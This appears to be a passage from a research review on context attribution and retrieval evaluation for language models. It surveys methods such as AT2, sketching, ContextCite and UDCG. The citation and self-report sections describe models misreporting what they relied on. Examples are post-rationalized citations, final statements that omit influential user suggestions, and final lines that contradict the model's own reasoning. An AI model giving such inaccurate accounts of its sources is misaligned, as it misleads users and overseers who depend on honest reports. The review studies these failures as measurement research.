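Language models use attention to process their context. For each new token, many small components called attention heads each assign weights to the earlier tokens. Averaging these weights over all heads gives an estimate of each passage's influence without extra runs of the model, but the estimate is unreliable. In the ContextCite tests, it performed nearly as well as ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but poorly with Phi-3-mini.

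Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how much to rely on each head. Their method is called AT2:

Score of passage i = sum over heads h of θₕ × (attention from the answer to passage i in head h)

AT2 fits the coefficients θₕ so that the scores predict the effects of random ablations. Training uses 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 runs, but is needed only once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate equation to each answer with many ablations. It requires access to the model's internal calculations, so researchers can't use it on models they can reach only through a company's servers.

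A newer method applies this idea to "System One" models, language models adapted to choose among fixed options without writing any text. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) trained a similar equation to predict leave-one-out scores from attention. It adds 2% to 7% to the time a decision takes. They tested it on 3,279 questions for which human annotators had marked the relevant evidence, and it ranked marked evidence first more often than leave-one-out did.

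Jevidence can outperform the scores it learned from. To find where the difference arose, Cheng and colleagues sorted the questions for two models. On questions where removing one marked item lowered the probability of the chosen answer by at least 0.05, Jevidence led by only 1.2 points for one model and 4.6 for the other. It led by 20 to 42 points on the remaining questions, which include those with redundant evidence and those the model could answer without the document.

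They aimed to find relevant evidence, and the result is an improvement for that purpose. It also means that Jevidence gives high scores to evidence the model didn't need, which would be an error in a measure of causal influence.

### Sketching

Also in November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues showed in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* how to estimate all leave-one-out scores with a number of runs that does not grow with the length of the context. They give each passage a setting between 0 (fully visible) and 1 (hidden), which controls how much attention the model can pay to it. They then calculate the slope and curvature of the answer's log probability as all the settings begin to move together in a random direction. They repeat this for several directions and use the results to estimate the effect of hiding each passage on its own.

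For a permitted error of ε, the number of runs is proportional to

√log(1/ε) ÷ ε

Halving the error therefore requires slightly more than twice as many runs. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The accuracy guarantee holds only if the model is "stable", which roughly means that the more complicated parts of its response shrink quickly. There is little evidence of this so far. The experiment used one question, twelve passages and a 1-billion-parameter model. The estimated terms did shrink, but only after the researchers set aside the passage containing the answer and measured it directly. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that twelve ordinary runs might be faster. Each sketching run also takes more computation than an ordinary one.

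Hiding a passage while keeping its place in the sequence differs slightly from deleting it, and Liu's padding experiment showed that hiding can itself do damage. Even a perfect sketch would give two redundant passages a score of zero each, because that is their true leave-one-out score.

### How researchers test the scores

The two most common tests both come from removing passages. One removes the k passages with the highest scores:

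Top-k drop = log P(answer with all passages) − log P(answer without the top k)

The second metric, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), uses random ablations. For each ablated context, the sum of the remaining passages' scores serves as a prediction. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities of the answer.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that both tests are partly circular. Exact leave-one-out achieves the best possible top-1 drop by definition, and LDS scores methods on what ContextCite is built to do. They compared four methods on nine combinations of model and dataset, and ContextCite had the highest LDS in every one. TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal representations instead of the answer's probability, always had the lowest.

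The tests are still useful despite the circularity, because predictions about new ablations can fail and the effect of removal is the right target for a measure of influence. But the tests miss some of the same things the methods miss. With a redundant pair, the top-1 drop is zero whether a method ranks one of the pair or an irrelevant passage first. With the joint pair, the leave-one-out scores are twice as large as the Shapley values, but both get an LDS of 0.82 over the four contexts because LDS is a rank correlation and ignores this difference in scale.

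### Knowledge in the weights

Trinh and colleagues designed a test that does not depend only on the answer's probability. They fine-tuned three models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B) on a collection of cybersecurity texts, so they knew what had been added to the weights. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they built a context from six segments, three from the training collection and three from a collection they had kept out of the fine-tuning. They then ran ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley.

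Their first measure asks whether a method's top k segments are sufficient and necessary for correct answers. They calculate it on the model before fine-tuning:

Gain = accuracy with full context − accuracy with no context

Utility = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with no context) ÷ gain

Removal impact = (accuracy with full context − accuracy without the top k) ÷ gain

Base-model context attribution score = √(utility × removal impact)

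On Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top three segments were enough to restore the whole benefit of the context (a utility of 1.00). Removing them lost less than half of that benefit (a removal impact of 0.44) because the other three segments carried much of the same information.

A second measure, cross-model consistency, compares a method's rankings before and after fine-tuning, giving the most weight to the top places. It ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. A third measure, the attribution preservation score, is the harmonic mean of the first two and never exceeded 0.48. Trinh and colleagues conclude that rankings depend on what the model already knows. But two random rankings of six segments would have a consistency of about 0.32, so the lowest results are barely above chance. Some of the disagreement could also be noise in the methods, which could be measured by running each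 method twice on the same model.

The last measure, source separation precision, uses the scores to predict whether each segment came from the fine-tuning collection. It assumes that a model relies less on a segment if it has already learned the contents. The best method was right 52% of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen segment of one kind scores higher than one of the other kind, was also about 0.5.

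This is good evidence that nobody should use these scores to distinguish information in the context from knowledge in the weights, but weaker evidence that the scores mismeasure influence. The labels record which collection a segment came from, not what the model relied on when it answered. A model can still rely on the text of a familiar segment in its context, and it may have learned the contents of an unfamiliar one before the fine-tuning. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM tended to fall after fine-tuning, as a measure of influence should when a model needs its context less.

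Labels based on behaviour give a somewhat better result. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, such as a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model reported the new value, they classed the claim as coming from the context, and if it repeated the old one, as coming from the weights. Across six models, leave-one-out separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.67. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed token with and without the whole context gave an average AUC of 0.79, which they still consider too inaccurate to act on.

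### Supporting passages with low scores

Suppose a user asks whether a command works in an old version of a programming library. The retrieved documentary evidence correctly shows that it does, but the model's weights already contain this information, so the documentation scores near zero. Trinh and colleagues use a case like this to argue that current methods fail. In their view, a passage that supports a correct answer should score highly even if the model's weights also contain the information. Otherwise, a system that discards low-scoring passages could remove the evidence a reader needs to check the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same behaviour as unintuitive but consistent with their aim of finding what caused a statement.

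The low score is correct as a measure of causal influence, because the answer would have been the same without the passage. It does not show that the passage is irrelevant or fails to support the answer. Groundedness measures support directly, so a developer who wants to keep evidence for readers should use that instead.

Shapley values have the same problem. They gave credit to the redundant pair because some of the contexts contained neither passage. Knowledge in the weights acts like another redundant copy, but it is present in every run. If the probability of the answer is 0.9 with or without the passage, the passage's Shapley value is zero. An experiment like that of Trinh and colleagues can avoid this because it includes a version of the model from before the fine-tuning. If that version gave the answer with probability 0.1, and either the passage or the fine-tuning raised this to 0.9,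 each would get a share of 0.4. Outside such experiments, there is rarely a version of the model that lacks only the relevant knowledge.

A score of zero also doesn't mean that the model ignores the passage. When Abbas and colleagues changed a value in the passages, between 84% and 99% of the claims they could classify followed the new value, depending on the model. Their comparison with and without context detected this poorly, partly because it identified what a model knew, and models often used the passage even when they knew the answer. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date more often when the replacement was further away, in 16.3% of cases at 120 to 200 years compared with 4.6% at 2 to 5 years. A passage can therefore pass an error on to the answer even if deleting it changes nothing, and testing for this requires changing what the passage says.

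## Whether citations and explanations reveal influence

Most people who read a model's answer see citations, and sometimes the model's own statement of what it used, but never an attribution score computed from outside the model. The model generates both the citations and the statement as text, just as it generates the answer, so neither measures influence.

### Support, reliance and dependence

A citation can suggest that the source supports the claim, that the model relied on the source when it wrote the claim, and that the claim would have been different without it. These three properties can come apart, as some invented cases show:

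| What happened | Source supports the claim | Model relied on it | Answer would differ without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recalls that Berlin is Germany's capital, then cites a page that agrees | Yes | No | No |
| The model copies "Berlin" from the page, but would have known it anyway | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model copies a new office's telephone number from the page | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A reader who checks the cited page will approve all three citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation "correct" if the source supports the statement, and "faithful" if the source also had a causal effect on the statement. It calls the first case in the table "post-rationalization", in which the model answers from its weights and then finds a document that agrees.

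The second case is common. Abbas and colleagues changed values in retrieved passages and found 220 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could state the original value without any passages. For 191 of these claims, the model still followed the altered passage. Deleting the passage would not reveal this reliance, and altering it can also fail to reveal reliance if the model uses the passage but rejects an implausible edit.

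### Planting words in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite sources, on real search queries from the Natural Questions dataset. The model received five Wikipedia passages per question and wrote an answer with citations. They then took a cited statement, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document, and ran the model again. A bare phrase is not evidence, so they treated a citation to the altered document as a sign of post-rationalization.

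The model cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it had previously judged that document relevant but not cited it. The rate was 55% for documents it had cited for something else and 12% for random documents. The original statement reappeared in 63% to 70% of runs, and these rates cover only those runs.

Wallat and colleagues' figure of up to 57% unfaithful citations is the rate at which a planted phrase attracted a citation in one model, under the condition with the highest rate. The experiment did not measure the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Command R+ can attach several citations to one statement, so it could also have taken the fact from the original source and cited the altered document in addition. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the planted text does not change how the model produces its answer.

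Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and found much lower rates. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original choice. They also subtracted the rate at which the model cited the same passage without the planted words:

Attributable rate = P(cites passage with planted words) − P(cites passage without them)

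The attributable rate for relevant but uncited passages was 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on one based on other web text. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

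The model may have cited the cartoon passage because it was following instructions. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and after the edit the cartoon passage contained part of the claim. The researchers raise this possibility but have not checked by hand how often it applies. The test is good evidence that wording can determine which passage a model cites, but weaker evidence about where the answer came from.

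Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Given the same fixed passages, none cited detectably more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one question set. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, because the training rewarded correct answers even when the citations were wrong.

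### Citations for claims from memory

The experiment by Abbas and colleagues gives more direct evidence of where a claim came from. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims that kept the original value after the edit had a citation, compared with 93% to 98% of the claims that followed the passages. The presence of a citation was therefore almost useless for telling whether the model had used its sources.

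Identifying claims that a model makes from memory requires careful editing of the passages it is given. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could still read the correct year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". The unchanged titles roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory.

Abbas and colleagues also ran an automatic checker that estimates whether a passage supports a claim. It did no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. They attribute this to the model choosing citations that agree with what it answered from memory. That would be true in ordinary use, but not in this experiment, because the edit had removed the original value from every passage. A competent checker should have detected the mismatch, so the result mainly shows that this checker was poor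 at comparing specific values. Even a perfect checker would miss post-rationalization when the source and the model's memory agree.

### A perfect citation score in ProvenAI

Faizan and Alharthi (2026) score citations and influence separately in *ProvenAI*. They ran a 3-billion-parameter model on 7,405 HotpotQA questions, but measured influence only in individual examples because of the computation required. In the one example they report, the question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American, and cited exactly the two documents that annotators had marked as supporting the answer.

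Faizan and Alharthi then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn:

Influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the documents cited

Both changes range from 0 to 1. One cited document fell below the threshold for influence, while seven uncited documents reached it. Faizan and Alharthi call this a "citation-influence gap" and suggest that passages about other American filmmakers reinforced the answer.

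The example illustrates how a perfect citation score and an influence score can disagree, but it doesn't establish that the uncited documents affected the verdict. The mean influence was 0.97 out of 1, so no document can have scored below about 0.65. The "weak" document was weak only relative to the others, because the threshold was the median score for that question. The system also allowed at most two citations, so at least eight documents had to go uncited. Since the score counts changes in wording, the model could have given the same verdict in different words after every removal. Faizan and Alharthi report neither a placebo edit nor a rerun of the original prompt.

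### Asking the model what it relied on

A model could instead state directly whether its answer depended on something in the context. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. The user suggested the correct answer in one version of each question and a wrong answer in the other. The prompt told the model to end with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none".

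They compared this line with the results of their rerun test. In that test, a suggestion is influential if the model adopts it but gives the same answer in at most one of four runs without it. A suggestion the model does not adopt counts as non-influential.

A model can fail by omitting an influential suggestion or by crediting one that made no difference. Balanced accuracy gives both errors equal weight:

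Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of non-influential suggestions not credited)

A model that always credits the suggestion scores 0.50, as does one that never does. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. These are six of them:

| Model | Credited when influential | Credited when not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
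| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models credited at most 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini omitted far fewer of these, but only because it credited most suggestions, whether or not they had changed its answer.

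### Training the final statement

Zhou and colleagues developed a training method called CREDIT. They collect a model's own responses, use reruns to find which items were influential, and rewrite only the final line to match those findings. They then fine-tune the model on the corrected responses. The training data covers user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI.

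On a test set of 105 trivia questions with user suggestions, balanced accuracy rose in all four open models:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 |

When Zhou and colleagues assigned the final lines to random examples instead, Qwen3-8B scored 0.50, so the improvement did not come from learning the format. The fairer comparison with the frontier models uses the same 1,708 questions for both. On those, the trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81, still well above the best frontier score of 0.66.

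Part of this success requires no knowledge of influence, however. A model rarely adopts a wrong suggestion unless the suggestion influenced it, so a rule that credits the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion scores 0.76 to 0.89 overall. The harder test includes only matching answers, so this rule scores 0.50 by construction. On the larger question set, the three main trained models scored 0.69 to 0.75 on that test, compared with 0.50 to 0.66 for the frontier models. So the statements carry information that a reader couldn't get by comparing the answer with the suggestion, but they are less reliable than the headline figures imply.

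### Why acknowledgment in the reasoning did not reach the answer

Many models write out reasoning before their final answer. Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influence in this reasoning by adding a sentence saying that the user's suggestion was shaping the answer. This worked in the reasoning, where balanced accuracy reached 0.74, but accuracy remained at 0.50 in the final statement, which is what the user sees.

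One possible cause was that training had taught the model to write "none", because the training examples kept its original final line, which was usually "none" even when the suggestion had been influential. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the training without counting that line. The scores were almost the same, at 0.73 and 0.50, and the model credited none of the 52 influential suggestions in the test in its final line.

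The most likely remaining explanation is that the training taught the model to write a certain sentence at a certain place. The training didn't reward agreement between that sentence and the final line. Training only the final-answer section gave a balanced accuracy of 0.88, which fits this explanation. After CREDIT training, 26% of responses whose reasoning contained a draft of the statement had a final line that contradicted the draft, up from 2% before training. These results show that honest-looking reasoning doesn't guarantee an honest final statement, but they don't identify the internal mechanism.

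### What a self-report follows

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov et al., 2026) investigates what determines whether a model reports that its answer came from "context" or "knowledge". As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to generate later tokens. The researchers changed these stored results after the model had answered but before they asked it for the answer's source.

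In one example, a document says that the capital of France is Tokyo, and the model answers "Tokyo" and reports that the answer came from context. Researchers removed the document's stored results or replaced them with those of an irrelevant document, without changing those for the question and answer. Neither intervention ever changed the report in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, even though the models could quote the new document.

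They then did the reverse, taking two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copying the stored results for the question and answer from one run to the other. In every eligible case, the report changed to match the run that the results came from. The model was therefore basing its report on information it had stored while answering, rather than rereading the document.

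That information may not be a record of influence. Before the experiment, Afendulev and colleagues checked that the models knew each fact without a helpful document. Yet when a document correctly stated that the capital was Paris, the models reported "context" for an answer they would have given anyway. Under Zhou and colleagues' rule, this is a false attribution. Afendulev and colleagues leave open the possibility that the stored information shows only that a relevant document was present. They also analyzed only runs in which the original answer and report were as expected, so the experiment can't show how accurate such reports are in general.

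### Identifying the part of the prompt that mattered

A harder task for a model is to name which of several items most influences its answer. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, divide a prompt into three components, remove each in turn, and sample five answers each time. They then ask the model which removal would change its answer most.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to calculate how many hours two people would need for a 360-piece puzzle if one placed four pieces a minute and the other two. The prompt also told it to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. It gave the correct answer, one hour, in all five original runs. Removing each component had these effects:

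| Component removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Puzzle size and working speeds | 1 of 5 |
| Request for the answer in hours | 5 of 5 |
| Instruction to give a smaller number | 0 of 5 |

The model's explanation listed the instruction to give a smaller number as the most important influence, although the model never followed that instruction. The explanation was wrong about the model's behavior, even though it was a plausible account of what the prompt asked for.

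This is one of nine kinds of question in the benchmark, where models must also predict whether an edit would change their answer. Zeng and colleagues score each model by how much it beats a simple guess based on its usual behavior. The best of 18 models beat the guess by 0.147 on average. The scale nominally runs to 1, but there is less room for improvement when the guess is already accurate. If edits change only 5% of a model's answers, always guessing "no change" is right 95% of the time, so the model can improve on it by at most 0.05.

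Reinforcement learning on such questions improved the average score in three families of open models. But the models were not consistently better at predicting their own behavior than one another's, and in one comparison a trained Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behavior better than the Llama model itself did. Accurate self-reports may therefore come from general knowledge of how language models behave rather than from access to the model's own workings.

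### Where trained reports could replace reruns

Rerunning the model is still more accurate. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a single rerun without the suggestion matches their four-run labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this is slightly optimistic because that rerun was one of the four. A trained report is more useful when a rerun is impractical. A user may have only one response, removing a tool result may disrupt the rest of an agent's task, and testing every item in a long context may require too many reruns. CREDIT needs reruns only during training, after which the model produces its report along with the answer.

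A developer could also use the reports to decide which items to test, but would miss any influential item that the model left out. Across six kinds of information, the trained Qwen3-8B made 339 errors in 2,121 scored responses, and 197 of these were omissions. For example, when asked which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*, the model answered "Bobby Ewing" in all four reruns without a suggestion from the user. When the user suggested J.R. Ewing, it gave that wrong answer and reported relying on nothing. It made the opposite error when a user correctly suggested that Monopoly has 32 houses. It gave the same answer in every rerun without the suggestion, but reported that it would not have. Both kinds of error were more common when the model's answers varied between reruns, which is when a user would most need an accurate report.

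Accuracy also falls when items compete. With two items supporting different answers, the three main trained models scored 0.75 to 0.79. When the influential item was another AI's answer, the Qwen models credited it only 8% to 9% of the time. Training on one kind of information also does not carry over to the others. After training on user suggestions alone, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Even the full training barely helped with notes in the system prompt, and the model still omitted 72% of the influential ones.

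## How well retrieval scores predict answer quality

Ablations, attribution scores and trained reports all require running the model, often many times. Computing a retrieval score requires only a ranked list and relevance labels, so a developer can compare dozens of search settings before running the model. How useful that comparison is depends on how well the scores predict answer quality.

### Ten contexts for each question

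In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well retrieval scores predict answer quality. For each question, they retrieved 25 passages, drew ten random sets of five, and had a model answer the question from each set. Half of the sets contained at least one relevant passage. The researchers ranked the sets by outcome, with correct answers first, refusals second and wrong answers last, and calculated the rank correlation between this order and the order given by a retrieval score. Because all ten sets belong to the same question, the correlation can't arise from some questions being easier than others.

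One study tested six open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on five question sets. The correlation between nDCG and answer quality ranged from 0.236 (Qwen 7B on general-knowledge questions) to 0.752 (Llama 70B on biomedical ones), and averaged 0.54 over the 30 combinations. Classical scores thus predict answer quality, though imperfectly. Precision, which ignores the order of the passages, correlated more strongly than nDCG in all 30 combinations and averaged 0.58.

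The rules of the test probably raised these correlations. The prompt told the models to abstain if the passages lacked the answer, and an answer counted as correct only if at least one passage was relevant, so a correct answer from the model's weights alone got no credit. Half of the sets had no relevant passage and could never produce a correct answer, and any score that detects relevant passages will rank those sets low. Had the models been free to answer from their weights, they would have answered correctly on some of those sets. The rule makes sense for uses such as medicine, where a developer may prefer no answer to one without a source, but the correlations may not carry over to a general chatbot.

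### Distractors and the UDCG score

nDCG gives every irrelevant passage a grade of zero, whether it is harmless or misleading. Trappolini and colleagues measure how misleading a passage is by showing it to the model alone. Since the passage lacks the answer, the model should decline to respond:

Distracting effect = 1 − P(model declines, given only this passage)

Each model then received one relevant passage and four distractors. Replacing weak distractors (an effect below 0.2) with strong ones (above 0.8) lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Qwen 7B, for example, dropped from 87.8% to 78.7%. Recall, precision and nDCG are the same in both conditions.

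Their alternative, utility and distraction-aware cumulative gain (UDCG), includes this harm. It also grades relevant passages by the probability that the model answers when it sees only that passage, because a model may fail to find the answer in a convoluted text. For k passages:

UDCG = σ[(sum of grades of relevant passages − γ × sum of distracting effects) ÷ k]

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which keeps the score between 0 and 1, and γ is usually 1/3. Four invented sets of five passages show how it works:

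| Set | Calculation inside σ | UDCG |
|---|---|---|
| A: one relevant (0.9), four weak distractors (0.1 each) | (0.9 − 0.4/3) ÷ 5 = 0.153 | 0.538 |
| B: one relevant (0.9), four strong distractors (0.9 each) | (0.9 − 3.6/3) ÷ 5 = −0.060 | 0.485 |
| C: five weak distractors (0.1 each) | (0 − 0.5/3) ÷ 5 = −0.033 | 0.492 |
| D: five strong distractors (0.9 each) | (0 − 4.5/3) ÷ 5 = −0.300 | 0.426 |

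UDCG ranks A above B, which nDCG can't do if the relevant passage has the same rank in both. But it also ranks C above B, which is probably a mistake. Set C lacks the answer, so the best outcome is a refusal, whereas the models in the distractor test answered correctly 76% to 84% of the time with sets like B. Setting γ below 0.29 would rank B above C.

UDCG's correlation with the outcomes averaged 0.64 over the 30 combinations. A version with learned weights for each position did no better. Trappolini and colleagues report that the learned version improved on nDCG by an average of 36%, or 10 points. Their published correlations show a 10-point gain, but from a base of 0.54, that is an increase of about 18%.

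Their results on Natural Questions show where the gain comes from, because UDCG differs from nDCG in three ways:

| Score | Average correlation over six models |
|---|---|
| nDCG | 0.52 |
| Without the discount for rank (precision) | 0.55 |
| With graded usefulness as well | 0.58 |
| With distractors as well (UDCG) | 0.61 |

Each change adds 0.02 to 0.03, so the penalty for distractors matters no more than the other two.

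Distractors have a clearer effect on how models fail. In another experiment, Trappolini and colleagues chose the best five of 25 passages for each question. The 25 included relevant passages for 87% of questions, which set the upper limit on correct answers. With passages chosen by ordinary relevance labels, the models answered 72% to 78% of questions correctly and 9% to 18% wrongly. Choosing by graded usefulness and distracting effect raised correct answers by less than two points, but cut wrong answers to between 3% and 11%. Most of the benefit came from models declining to answer questions they would otherwise have got wrong.

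UDCG isn't a pure component score because its grades come from the model that will write the answers. It has to be recalculated for each new model and requires access to token probabilities. It still takes less computation than generating an answer from every set of passages, since the model reads each passage once and UDCG uses only the first token of its response.

### Scoring each document by the answer it yields

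*Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) proposes eRAG, a retrieval score that uses the answering model. eRAG gives the model one document at a time, compares each answer with the reference answer, and uses the result as the document's relevance grade. It then combines the grades using an ordinary retrieval score, such as precision or nDCG.

In one set of tests, eRAG predicted answer quality far better than human relevance labels did. The tests used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares the order of every pair of items. With BM25 as the retriever, the best correlation for scores based on human labels was 0.22 on Natural Questions and 0.14 on HotpotQA, while the best for eRAG was 0.53 and 0.63. But when Trappolini and colleagues tested eRAG, its correlations averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.13 to 0.44, and it did worse than nDCG in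 all 30 combinations they tested.

Trappolini and colleagues give two reasons. eRAG ignores the damage that distractors do, and it graded the answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that often misjudges whether an answer is right. The second reason applies to their own version of eRAG, because Salemi and Zamani used exact match for the question-answering datasets. The later test therefore didn't evaluate the original method.

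The two papers also measured different things. Salemi and Zamani calculated the correlation across questions. If a model already knows an answer, it may give that answer whichever document it sees, so both the eRAG score and the final answer will look good even if the retriever found nothing useful. This could explain why eRAG had its highest correlation on HotpotQA, where a single document usually isn't enough. Trappolini and colleagues compared sets of passages for the same question, which removes this effect. They also gave no credit for answers that came from the model's weights.

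The choice of model may also have raised eRAG's correlations. Salemi and Zamani mainly used T5-small, a model with 60 million parameters, in a setup that processes each of 50 documents separately before combining them, much as eRAG does. When they instead put ten documents into a single prompt, as most current systems do, eRAG's correlations were consistently lower, though not significantly. Their result is good evidence that eRAG scores can predict which questions a small system will answer correctly, but it doesn't show that the scores can identify the better of two sets of passages.

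### Predicting what retrieval adds

A correct answer may owe nothing to the retrieved documents. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, therefore measured the gain over an answer without documents:

Utility = (quality with documents − quality without) ÷ quality without

One study tested Llama-3-8B on web search queries with up to 15 passages. It defined quality as the similarity between the answer and the closest relevant document, and utility as the relative gain in quality, so a rise from 0.80 to 0.84 is a utility of 0.05. The retrieval score nDCG had only a small positive correlation with utility, and the correlation shrank as passages were added. Still, more effective retrievers generally led to better answers on average.

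These findings are compatible, because the other influences on individual answers tend to cancel out in averages. In a later experiment by the same researchers, Llama-3-8B's average F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, was 0.33 with BM25, 0.40 when a second model reranked BM25's results, and 0.48 with a dense retriever. A developer choosing between these three would have been right to pick the strongest retriever, even if its score was little help in predicting the quality of any particular answer.

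That experiment, reported in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026), tested whether a system could predict the gain while running. A running system has no relevance labels, so it must estimate retrieval quality from signals such as the top passage's score or the similarity among the passages. For each of the three retrievers, Tian and colleagues correlated five such estimates with both the gain and the quality of the final answer. Of the 30 correlations, 29 were below 0.25. Combining the estimates with other signals, such as the model's confidence in its answer, raised the correlation to at most 0.26 for the gain and 0.40 for answer quality.

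The gain from retrieval is harder to predict because it also depends on what the model would have answered without documents. When asked who won the most Most Valuable Player awards in the NBA, the model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar without documents, but answered incorrectly when given a relevant passage that mentioned a player's record six awards without naming him. The passage would still score highly on relevance.

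*Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) found similar limits with two other models and three question sets. Predictors that used only the distribution of retrieval scores mostly had correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 with the gain from retrieval. A model trained to read the question and passages reached 0.50 at best, and one that also read the answers with and without retrieval reached 0.89. That last prediction requires both answers, so it can help the system choose between them but can't avoid the work of generating them.

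In one setup, retrieval lowered the quality score for more than 30% of HotpotQA questions. The score measures similarity to a reference answer, so this figure can include answers that stayed correct and changed only slightly in wording.

### Answers lost on the way to the prompt

Recall measures what the search found, but the software may discard some of it before the model sees it. In *Recall Is Not Enough*, Bala (2026) studied systems that split the retrieved documents into snippets and pack some of them into 160 tokens, or roughly 120 words. Bala checked whether the exact words of the reference answer were still in the selected text.

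In 27% of the HotpotQA cases where the search found every relevant document, the answer didn't survive. F1 averaged 0.20 in these cases, compared with 0.61 when the answer survived. Across all cases, recall alone explained 8.5% of the variation in F1, while recall and answer survival together explained 25.7%.

One objection is that checking whether the context contains the answer is nearly circular, since a model can hardly copy an answer that isn't there. In Bala's comparison of two packing methods on 2WikiMultihopQA, one method included text from more of the relevant documents but preserved the answer no more often, and its F1 was no higher. This partly addresses the objection, because covering more of the relevant documents didn't help by itself.

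The 27% figure overstates the loss somewhat, because the answer sometimes remained in different words. It also reflects an unusually tight limit and a 3-billion-parameter model. A system with room for the full documents would not need to discard anything.

Scores based on the content of passages, rather than on which documents the search returned, have also predicted answer quality well in other studies. *Beyond Relevance* counts how many of the needed facts the passages contain, and finds that this count is most closely linked to answer quality when the search and the answer have the same goal. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), claim recall, the share of claims in the reference answer that the retrieved text supports, had a correlation of nearly 0.7 with human ratings of the answers. According to the paper, it is implausible that document relevance explains the whole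 correlation. Another possible cause is that some reference answers contain simple, widely repeated claims, which are easy both to find and to state from memory.

### When recall falls and answers stay the same

Engineers who build vector databases use "recall" in another sense. A dense retriever searches for the passages whose numerical representations are closest to the question's. Exact search is slow in large collections, so most systems use approximate nearest neighbour (ANN) search. Recall is then the share of the k closest passages that the approximate search returns, whether or not they are relevant.

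In *ANN Search*, Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026) lowered this kind of recall from 1.0 to 0.4 by replacing up to six of the ten closest passages with the next closest. On three question sets with human reference answers, the average grade a language-model judge gave Llama-3.1-8B's answers varied by no more than 0.07 points out of 10.

This result is useful for tuning a database, because reaching very high recall can take several times as much computation. But it doesn't show that a system can lose relevant documents without harm. The replacement passages were almost as close to the question as the originals, and an alternative score based on these distances fell by at most 7%. All the grades were between 8.6 and 9.2, which left little room for improvement, and the experiment didn't test recall below 0.4. The answers might have been nearly as good with much worse passages, or with none.

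### Korean civil complaints

Kim and Lee (2025) report in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?* that higher recall was associated with worse answers. They collected 1,039 questions that citizens had sent to Korea's Ministry of Economy and Finance, along with the ministry's expert replies. For each answer, one of three retrievers found 200 passages of law, one of two rerankers chose the best 20, and either GPT-4o or the Korean model EXAONE-3.5 wrote the answer. GPT-4o then judged whether the conclusion and reasoning matched the expert's.

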